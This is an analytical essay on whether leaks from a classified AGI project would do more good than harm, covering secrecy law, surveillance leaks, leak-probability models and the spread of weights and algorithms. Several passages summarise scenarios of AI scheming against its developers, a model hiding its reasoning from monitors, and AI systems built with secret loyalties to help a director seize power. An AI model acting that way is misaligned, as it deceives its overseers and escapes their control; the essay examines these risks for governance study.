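# Would leaks from a classified AGI project do more good than harm?

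## What a classified AGI project is and what counts as a leak

In a classified AGI project, a state runs or controls an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the work is legally secret. AGI means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Some writers discuss superintelligence, meaning AI systems well beyond human ability at everything. A leak, or unauthorized disclosure, means giving classified information to someone not cleared to receive it, whatever the motive.

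It is hard to say whether leaks from a classified AGI project would do more good than harm, because the same secrecy would cover both technology that rivals or criminals could misuse and the decisions of a small group of people whom almost nobody outside could check.

### What there is to keep secret

The most valuable part of an AGI project would be the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a model as just a large file of numbers on a server. Anyone who copies the file and has the hardware can run the model without repeating the years of work and spending that produced it.

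An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems cheaper or more capable. A person can leak one from memory. Aschenbrenner compares AI labs with quantitative trading firms, where an hour's conversation could give a competitor the firm's entire advantage. He guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough.

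A project's secrets also include facts about the project itself: who may give which orders, what the safety tests found, which warnings reached the director, and how the director responded.

Classification is an official's formal decision that releasing a piece of information would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need to know may then see it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels by expected damage, with Top Secret reserved for "exceptionally grave damage". The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or spare an agency embarrassment, but an employee who believes officials have broken this rule still may not publish the information.

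Compartmentalization divides secret work so that each person knows only the part they need. The engineer who trains a model might never see the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, and the tester might never learn what the leadership concluded from them. This limits what any one leaker can reveal. It also makes it harder for a would-be leaker to judge what they have seen, since the information that explains it may be in a compartment they cannot access.

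### Two proposals

Nobody outside government can describe a real classified AGI project, but people have published designs for one. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The argument for a government project in *Situational Awareness* starts with the risk that AGI weights will be stolen. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that China, if it made this its first priority, could probably steal the weights from a private lab even after a crash security programme. Reducing the odds to below 10% would, on this estimate, take more or less a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that only a state can vet employees intensely enough, threaten them with prison for leaking and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). He describes data centres cut off from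 outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would all work in SCIFs, the sealed rooms that American agencies use for handling secrets. They would undergo regular integrity tests and constant monitoring, have less freedom to leave, and see only the information in their own silo. Running any code would require sign-off from several people. These measures don't distinguish between an employee who sells the weights and one who reports a crime.

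Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, share the worry about theft and also worry about the people in charge. They wrote the proposal for Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, after a year of interviews with more than a hundred specialists. If one department is to oversee the project, they expect it to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear nonproliferation. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted doubted that any department could run frontier AI day to day, so Harris and Harris expect a public-private partnership in which the labs build the system and officials closely supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. New data centres would go up far from cities, partly because municipal records and freedom-of-information requests could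 reveal sensitive details.

They write in a footnote to their report that, because official clearances take so long, private background checks might do the job better and faster. A project staffed this way might be only partly classified, and an employee who disclosed the unclassified part might face a trade-secret or breach-of-contract claim but no charge under secrecy law.

Harris and Harris acknowledge a tension in their design. If the project succeeds, a handful of people will control an extraordinarily powerful technology, yet the group has to stay small and the information behind its major decisions has to be "closely held to prevent damaging leaks". They propose checks from the start. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, because labs at present filter what officials hear, and staff would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. These reports would go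 to project leaders and government decision-makers, but Harris and Harris also urge as much public transparency as the project allows, because they think credible democratic oversight would help the United States win allies.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates an American national project as very dangerous and unlikely to meet its own goals, in part because it would alarm other countries. It also allows for versions with less government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) deals with the extreme case, a single project under direct government control, and points out that such a project might monopolize computing power and so end frontier training everywhere else. That would matter a good deal for leaks, because independent researchers without a comparable system would have little chance of discovering a danger themselves.

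### What governments have announced

No classified AGI project has come to public notice as of late 2026. Several American programmes have names or slogans that suggest one.

The Genesis Mission is the programme most likely to be mistaken for a classified AGI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and official descriptions liken it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it is a programme for using AI in science. According to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the aim is not to train a bigger chatbot, and the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them. The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents the mission alongside faster permits for data centres, technology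 exports and a competition for schools.

"Super Intelligence" in these titles means artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a policy task force. He had earlier promised an AI force modelled on the Space Force, a branch of the military, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The director of national intelligence leads the task force, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to the president and his chief of staff.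 It will not operate as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, under the charter the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Officials would then learn of these problems, but the public might not.

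The Department of Justice announced a separate task force in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating enforcement, including against foreign misuse of American AI, and drafting guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI. The FBI and the department's National Security Division are members. If an AI leak reached prosecutors, the task force would probably have a say in the case.

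It is debatable how reassuring the public silence is. Harris and Harris's interviewees all agreed that the energy footprint of a superintelligence cluster would be impossible to hide from adversaries. But satellite images show a data centre and its power lines, and a commercial site that had taken on secret government work would look much the same from above. The public evidence about China is even thinner. Harris and Harris mention reports that DeepSeek, a private Chinese lab, made certain employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. That suggests official interest in the company's secrets, which is well short of a state project.

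### Leaks and their neighbours

People use "leak" loosely for several acts that differ in who passes the information on, to whom, and with what permission.

Leakers don't always have a grievance or a cause. Jack Teixeira, an American Air National Guardsman, posted classified military documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, apparently to impress his friends there.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. AI lab employees did this when they told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights and that executives at some labs were shutting down calls for better security, though they were reporting on private companies, not a classified programme. Government whistleblowing can be legal, for instance when it goes through an inspector general, an agency's official watchdog. It can also be a leak, as when Daniel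 Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971.

In espionage, the insider serves a foreign power. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. The closest case in the AI industry is that of a former Google engineer who, as Harris and Harris recount, stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms.

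Hackers don't need a willing insider. Harris and Harris give the example of Chinese state-backed groups that obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft, which gave them full access to encrypted customer data in the cloud.

Authorized disclosure is publication by someone with the power to permit it. For example, in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The Army had withheld the information it judged most useful to others trying to build one.

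Disclosures can also be sorted by content, which matters at least as much for the consequences as the categories above. A document published in a newspaper reaches foreign intelligence services as soon as it reaches voters. A governance leak reveals information about decisions, authority, legality or ignored warnings that does not help anyone build or run the system, such as a memo showing that a director overruled a written safety objection. A technical leak reveals weights, algorithmic insights or other details that help others build, run or attack the system.

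In a mixed disclosure, the evidence of misconduct is also technically useful. Suppose officials put a model into service after tests had shown that it could hide its reasoning from its monitors. The test logs would prove the charge, but a reader could also learn from them how to defeat the monitoring. Even a plain complaint that a lab's security is poor could be useful to a thief. Harris and Harris blacked out parts of their own report and randomized the length of the gaps so that readers couldn't tell how much text was missing.

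### The basic legal position

The main US statute is the Espionage Act of 1917. It makes willfully passing information relating to the national defense to a person not entitled to receive it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each count. A separate section covers delivery to a foreign government and carries far heavier penalties. The Act therefore treats leakers differently from spies, but it does not distinguish between a leaker like Teixeira and one like Ellsberg.

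The Act has no public-interest defence, so a person charged over a leak cannot defend themselves by arguing that its public value outweighed its harm. At Ellsberg's trial in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the papers, and the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. Motive can still affect whether prosecutors bring charges and how severe the sentence is. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence either.

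Canada allows a public interest defense within tight limits. Its secrecy statute, long called the Security of Information Act, makes the defense available to certain intelligence insiders. The accused must have meant to expose a crime that someone was committing, or was about to commit, while performing official duties, and the court must find that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. Normally the accused must also have gone first to a senior official and then to the review body for national security, and waited a reasonable time for a response. The statute waives these steps if disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

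The requirement of a crime could matter a great deal in an AGI project, because running a dangerous system with too little testing may be reckless without breaking any law. An insider who exposed it would then have no defence, even in Canada.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about leaks often confuse three questions: whether a particular leak had good effects, whether the leaker was justified, and whether tolerating leaks of that kind is good policy.

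Whether a leak did good and whether the leaker was justified can easily have different answers. Imagine an engineer who sends a reporter a folder of AGI project files without reading most of them. One memo shows that the director ignored an order to halt training, the legislature steps in, and nobody happens to exploit the technical material in the rest of the folder. The leak did good, even though the engineer was reckless. Now imagine a colleague who tries every lawful channel, removes every technical detail and releases two pages. A rival government reads them as proof that the Americans are nearly finished, and speeds up its own programme. The colleague may have been justified, given everything they could have known, but the leak still had a bad result.

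A policy on leaks also affects people who appear in neither story. If a government lets conscientious leakers go free, it may encourage the next employee to leak, who may have misunderstood a document, and it offers spies a respectable excuse. It may also make the project's director behave better for fear of exposure. Someone can consistently think that one leaker did the right thing and that the law should still threaten people who do the same. The Canadian statute is meant to accommodate both views by keeping the prohibition and letting a court excuse the individual.

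## How exposure could correct a secret project

A leak prevents harm only if several things happen in order. The project must be hiding something harmful, and an insider must recognize it. Someone outside with the power to intervene must then learn of it, believe it, and act while there is still time to change course. If any of these steps fails, the leak prevents no harm and may still do damage.

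Exposure could often fail to correct a secret project even if each link in the chain were likely to hold. Suppose the project is hiding something harmful, and each of the other four links (recognition, belief, time and action) has an 80% chance of holding. If the links were independent, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. But one clear document might persuade the insider, an editor and a senator, so the real figure could be higher.

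### Where the chain can break

An insider can only disclose what somebody in the project has noticed. The worst problem may be one that nobody there has noticed, such as an AI system that behaves well in tests but pursues other goals once it has more freedom. Outside researchers with access to the system might find the problem, but a leak about the leadership's decisions would not reveal it.

Problems in a compartmentalized project are hard to recognize even when the evidence exists. The people who can see the whole project are mostly the people who made the decisions, and an engineer with one alarming test result has to be confident enough in it to risk prison to leak it.

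Outsiders may ignore a leak. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) describes cases in which insiders spoke out to little effect. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm about the agency's surveillance. Drake went to Congress, then to a reporter, and was prosecuted. According to Hagen, Edward Snowden's proof let him succeed in 2013 where they had failed.

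The Tuskegee syphilis study is a grimmer example. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis without properly treating them or telling them what they had. A group that included Bill Jenkins, one of the service's own employees, sent an editorial denouncing the study to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but nothing happened. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972 after repeated earlier attempts.

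An accusation about an AGI project would probably meet even more doubt. Few reporters or legislators could judge a technical claim for themselves, and the experts best qualified to advise them might work for the project.

Finally, outsiders may believe the leak and still do nothing useful. A legislator may lack the votes to cut off funding, or may decide that losing a race with a rival country would be worse than whatever the leak revealed.

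### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secret AGI development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He had in mind a company working with part of the White House, but most of his argument applies at least as well to a classified project.

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide what they have, because they fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. They could limit the project to a small number of people, since AI systems would do much of the research. That would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the newest systems are aligned, meaning they have the goals and constraints their developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read the reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

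These people would face unsettled questions, such as whether an AI system should report its own makers if they seem corrupt, and whether it is worth delaying the project to build a less powerful system whose thoughts people can monitor. Kokotajlo compares them to the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, then did calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects the AGI project's arguments to have equally high stakes but to rest less on calculation and more on speculation. He also thinks the White House would be slow to bring in outside experts because each of them could leak.

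Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned. If the systems are in fact aligned, those few people will have unprecedented power. They could use the AI to take over the government, or they could slide into abuse more gradually. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear a trial over their earlier recklessness and ask their AI systems how to avoid one.

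Kokotajlo argues that if project leaders keep the president uninformed, they risk a whistleblower alarming him into shutting the project down. If they bring him in early and ask for his help in keeping the technology from China, he becomes a partner, and his first thought about a later whistleblower will be "Traitor!" The White House can then help to suppress the story or discredit the source. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop a project that the president supports.

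The president or his appointees would have approved a classified project, so a leaker would have to look to Congress, the courts or the voters. Kokotajlo probably underrates them. A president can lose control of a secret programme that he authorized himself, as happened with warrantless wiretapping, although that took years.

He proposes a much broader remedy than leaking. He wants developers to publish what their best internal systems can do, along with a safety case, a documented argument that the systems don't endanger the public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, and employees could criticize the safety case in public without permission. The weights would stay secret. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem, and he thinks the downside is modest because rivals will find out much of the information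 anyway.

A leaked memo would provide only a small part of this. It could start a public argument about the project's decisions, but it wouldn't let ten thousand researchers test the models for hidden goals. If Kokotajlo is right that the most likely disaster is one the leadership has failed to notice, the strongest part of his argument supports outside access to the models and gives little support to leaks.

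A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that even full publicity would spread power. The commenter argued that if developers announced what they had and tried to set up a democratic process for deciding the AI's goals, the government would either take over the process or leave it to produce more or less random results. The government already controls a state project, so publicity couldn't cause a state takeover, but a scandal might move the project from one faction to another without making it more accountable.

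### Three things an insider might reveal

A reckless decision is the easiest kind of misconduct to document. Suppose the director orders a new model into service after the safety team has asked in writing for two more months of testing. An insider needs no special expertise to see what happened, and two pages could prove it. The director would deny that the decision was reckless, arguing that the remaining risk was tiny and that delay carried risks of its own, and outsiders without the test results could not easily tell who was right. But if the model isn't yet in service, somebody can reverse the order, so this kind of leak can work quickly.

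A suppressed safety failure is harder to recognize, because the evidence needs expert interpretation. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a case at OpenBrain, an American company that works closely with the White House. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The safety researchers have some evidence of this. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that the company's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming. Adversarial tests have raised warnings, and so have probes that look inside Agent-4 for signs of deceptive thinking. Sceptics at the company reply that the tests and probes produce false alarms, and that Agent-4 can't do much harm anyway while an older AI system monitors it in a secure data centre.

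In AI 2027, an insider leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government puts its own people on a committee that oversees the company. The leak reaches people who can stop the work, but they must judge the same ambiguous evidence, with a Chinese rival close behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and discovers what Agent-4 is doing. Even then, a few people control superintelligence, and the scenario's summary warns that they could use it to make their power permanent.

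The scenario presents one view of what is plausible, not evidence of what would happen. The same leak comes before both of its endings, so in the scenario exposure gives the right people a chance to stop the project but has little influence on whether they take it.

A plan to seize power would be the most shocking thing an insider could reveal, and perhaps the easiest for outsiders to defeat, since a coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would pass security tests and later act on those loyalties. They could also reserve the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

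Forethought, a research organization, illustrates the danger with an invented government programme, Project Prometheus. It begins in 2030 with dozens of human research teams. The director gradually replaces them with AI systems that answer only to him. He later orders these systems to plant a hidden loyalty to him in every new generation of AI, including those in the military's drones and tanks. When the president starts to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

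By the time the director in this story forms his plan, no human researchers are left to report it. A useful leak would have to come earlier, when the facts are much less dramatic. It might reveal, for example, that the director has unmonitored access to the best model or has dismissed the last team that could audit it. Insiders and newspaper readers may not see these facts as signs of a coup, because both have ordinary explanations. Such a leak could still help if it led a legislature to insist on audits and shared access. Forethought thinks leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, and these checks could remove it. Forethought recommends arranging the checks in advance and training AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, neither of which depends on a leaker.

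### Two surveillance leaks

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court warrant if it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 ordinarily required a warrant.

A few members of Congress knew about the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003 saying that he couldn't evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff. Outsiders like him are supposed to provide oversight, but he put a copy of the letter in a safe place and told nobody. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify the programme as lawful. President Bush renewed it without them,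 then made changes when they threatened to resign.

The New York Times reporters James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had the story of the NSA's warrantless wiretapping programme before the November 2004 election. The White House told the paper that publication would help terrorists, and the editors held the story for more than a year. They published it on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to reveal the programme in a book.

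The leak brought the surveillance under law and judicial supervision but did not end it. A federal judge ruled the programme unconstitutional in August 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the NSA had monitored them. In January 2007 the administration announced that it had put the surveillance under the authority of the special court. Congress then passed a law in 2008 that allowed much of this kind of interception without individual warrants, so long as the court approved the general procedures and the targets were foreigners abroad. The law also protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their part in the programme.

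Bush called the disclosure shameful and said that discussing the programme helped the enemy. Outsiders can't easily check this, because any evidence of lost intelligence would be secret. The inspectors general of five agencies reported in 2009 that some officials thought the programme had filled an important gap, while others had trouble saying what it had contributed. If its contribution was uncertain, the harm from exposing it is uncertain too.

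Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of documents, and the first stories appeared in June 2013. One revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Another described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails and other data from American internet companies. Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew about the phone records but couldn't legally contradict him in public.

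USA Today reported the bulk collection of phone records in 2006. Two of the companies denied taking part, the paper conceded that it couldn't confirm their involvement, and the collection went on for years. Snowden's documents included the court order to a phone company, which was much harder to deny.

Official bodies later agreed with much of the criticism of the phone-records programme. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorized the programme. Congress voted to end the bulk collection the following month, and the NSA stopped in November. Another appeals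 court found in 2020 that the collection had broken the law.

The same board was much less critical of PRISM. In July 2014 it reported that the law clearly authorized the core of the surveillance that includes PRISM and that this surveillance had produced valuable intelligence, though some aspects came close to being unconstitutional. So Snowden exposed one programme that courts later found unlawful and another that survived review almost intact.

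The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had done tremendous harm to national security, and that most of the documents he took concerned military and intelligence programmes with no connection to Americans' privacy. On the committee's account, most of the harm came from material that did nothing to expose the phone-records programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency called the scale of the loss staggering. The published versions of these assessments leave out most of the supporting evidence, and Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, disputed several of the committee's factual claims. But secrecy about the evidence doesn't show that the harm was small.

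### Whether exposure would come in time

The wiretapping programme ran for four years and two months before the public heard of it, and the administration put it under the court's supervision thirteen months later. The phone-records collection, which also began under Bush's 2001 order, ran for more than eleven years before Snowden's disclosures and ended 29 months after them.

These delays did harm, but they didn't make the surveillance irreversible. Congress could end the collection of phone records in 2015 about as easily as it could have in 2005. But an AGI project might pass a point after which nobody can correct it, because the AI resists correction or its owners no longer answer to anyone.

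The time available for exposure to correct a project is very uncertain. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, AI systems write code better than the best human programmers in March 2027. By September, a system called Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and by December, nine months after the first milestone, AI systems are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. If the leak took as long as the wiretapping story, newspapers would publish it more than three years after AI systems had reached that level. *AI 2027* stresses that these speeds are uncertain, and real progress could be far slower.

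Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. At such a company, a leak would reveal a capability only a few months early. Whether those months matter depends on how fast the systems are improving. A classified project might never announce its capabilities, so the public might learn of them only through a leak.

Exposure doesn't have to take years. The Guardian published its first Snowden story within days of meeting him. Most of the delay in both cases came earlier, before an insider with evidence reached a willing editor. The government could also respond quickly. Passing a law takes a long time, but an official with the authority to halt a training run could do it in an afternoon.

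The harder problem is that good evidence tends to arrive late. In the first weeks of a safety failure, the only evidence may be two odd test results and an engineer's concern. A leak at that stage leaves plenty of time to act, but few people will believe it, and the engineer may well be wrong. Six months later the evidence may be overwhelming, but it may be too late to act. Requiring the project to share its test results with outside experts from the start would ease this trade-off more than an insider's courage could, since the experts would already know what normal results looked like.

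### How likely it is that someone talks

The chance that a secret gets out within a given period depends partly on how many people know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for this. The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to show that claims such as a faked moon landing require an impossible amount of silence. For a constant number of insiders, the formula is

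$$L = 1 - e^{-t\,(1-(1-p)^{N})}$$

where L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the probability that any one of them gives it away in a year, on purpose or by accident.

The probability that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − p, so the probability that all N people keep it is (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them fails is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this result as a yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential in the formula converts that rate into a probability over t years.

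He estimated p from three secrets that did come out: PRISM, the Tuskegee study, and a scandal over unreliable forensic testimony at the FBI. For each, he took a maximum number of insiders and a time to exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. The PRISM figures, 30,000 people and six years, gave the lowest p, 0.00000409, or about four in a million. The FBI figures, 500 people and six years, gave the highest, 0.000245, or about one in four thousand.

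Suppose 1,000 people in an AGI project know the same damaging fact. With the lower p, the probability that at least one of them gives it away in a year is 1 − (0.99999591)^1000, or about 0.0041. With t = 1, the formula then gives L ≈ 0.41%. With the higher p, that probability is about 0.217, and L ≈ 19.5%. The probability of exposure within a year is therefore between about one in 250 and one in five, which is too wide a range to plan around.

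The formula has a mathematical flaw, though it hardly affects these numbers. The yearly rate can never exceed 1, so L can't exceed 63% in the first year, even if every person on Earth knows the secret, and no group can reach 95% in less than about three years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the constant-number formula week by week, and an imaginary cover-up by about two million telecoms employees reached 95% in 20 weeks. The result for a very large group therefore depends on whether one counts in years or weeks, but the difference is negligible for 1,000 people.

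The inputs are a much bigger problem. Hagen points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so p may be too high. Grimes accepts this possible bias but argues that his generous headcounts more than make up for it, since he counted the NSA's entire staff as insiders on PRISM.

Hagen considers such headcounts close to meaningless, because an agency's size is a poor guide to how many of its employees know a particular secret. If only 1,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, the same method gives a p thirty times higher, and the probability that a secret shared by 1,000 people comes out within a year rises from 0.41% to about 11%. Hagen also objects that Grimes started the clock on Tuskegee in 1947, when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, although the deception began in 1932. Using the full forty years lowers the estimate of p from that case by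 more than a third.

His most important criticism for an AGI project is that Grimes treats any leak as the end of the secret. But Klein, Drake and Binney all talked before Snowden did, and Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI scandal, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors and lost his job before anyone vindicated him. The formula estimates only the chance of a leak, so even a correct value of L would be an upper limit on the chance that exposure changes anything.

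The number of insiders in an AGI project might also shrink. Readers challenged the mathematics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for groups that change in size. The corrected formula adds up the exposure rate over time, so each departure slows the growth of the risk but does not reduce the risk already accumulated. If Kokotajlo's few dozen people are about fifty, even the higher value of p gives only a 1.2% probability of exposure in a year. People who believed that the project might kill everyone could be far more willing to talk than NSA staff were, but intense vetting and monitoring would make leaks less likely, and there are no data on which effect would be stronger. If AI systems replaced most of the fifty, as Forethought fears, the probability would fall further.

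## What others would gain from leaked weights, algorithms and capability details

A disclosure that exposes misconduct may also give away technology. How much harm this does depends on what leaks, what the recipients could already do without it, and who they are, since a criminal gang and a rival government would gain very different things from the same file.

### Weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can start using the model almost immediately if they have the hardware and a few engineers to set it up. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

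When a model's weights leak, the developer loses control over how people use it. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users and repair its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that releasing the weights permanently ends that control, because anyone can copy the file, run the model in private and remove the safeguards. The study covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the same would be true of leaked weights.

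Hardware limits what a recipient can do with leaked weights. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so a criminal gang could afford many of them, but an AGI might cost far more to run. A government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need large data centres, and its gain would depend on how many chips it had.

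Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have done little for China without the methods used to build it. He fears the theft of a model that can do AI research itself. A thief usually lacks skilled staff, but copies of such a model could do their work in developing the next system. The American lead would then vanish, even over a country that had been far behind. He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making AI safe, but a lead of one or two months leaves none.

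Nobody can take back leaked weights, though they go out of date. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone could download by the end of 2024, scores about 133. If GPT-4's weights had leaked on release day, the advantage of having them would have lasted less than two years. That is less reassuring if the leaked model is an AGI, because a model that can help design a pathogen can still do so after better models appear.

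The best-known leak of weights was of LLaMA, a family of language models made by Meta. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within days hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta had needed 2,048 high-end chips for about three weeks to train the largest version.

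The LLaMA leak shows how quickly weights spread, but it is weak evidence about how much harm an AGI leak would do. LLaMA was well behind GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and Meta had already published a paper explaining how it built the models. In June, two US senators warned Mark Zuckerberg that the leak could lead to fraud, malware and harassment. Nobody has publicly traced a major disaster to it, though smaller harms may well have gone uncounted. In July, Meta itself released the next version, Llama 2, with downloadable weights and permission for most commercial uses. The leak exposed no misconduct, so it had little public benefit to weigh against any harm.

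### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, is the most thorough public study of how algorithmic insights leak. Its definition of these insights includes techniques for training a model, improving it after the main training, running it more cheaply, and getting better answers from it.

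How easily an insight leaks depends partly on how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise, while a tuning trick may take only a few sentences to explain. A technique may also exist in several places at once, such as code, a design document and the memories of the people who built it, so protecting one copy does little to protect the others.

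Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Its central formula fits on one line, and the experts they consulted said an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Much of the work of finding such an idea is trying alternatives that fail, so a rival who hears what worked can skip that search.

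Weights give a recipient one model to use now, whereas an algorithmic insight can improve every model the recipient builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A lab that stole the method before it was published would have had no new model to run, but it could have made each later generation of its own models more useful. The two kinds of secret overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

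A leaked technique is of little use to a recipient without the chips, data and skilled engineers to make it work in their own system. A terrorist group that learned how to train a frontier model more efficiently still couldn't train one, though it could sell the information. Inexpensive methods for improving a finished model are an exception, because a small team could apply them to a model it had downloaded.

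The Chinese lab DeepSeek shows that good algorithms let a lab do much more with its hardware, but that it still needs a lot of hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

A project can't make people forget a leaked insight, so this loss is also irreversible. But some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them or a better technique replaces them, while others stay valuable for years.

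The RAND findings rest heavily on expert judgement. RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI research, safety and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They answered yes or no to whether each method of stealing insights was feasible for attackers at five levels, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion, and RAND combined their answers into a five-point scale. RAND then compared the attackers' perceived strength with that of the defences and adjusted its proposed security levels where they looked too weak or too strict.

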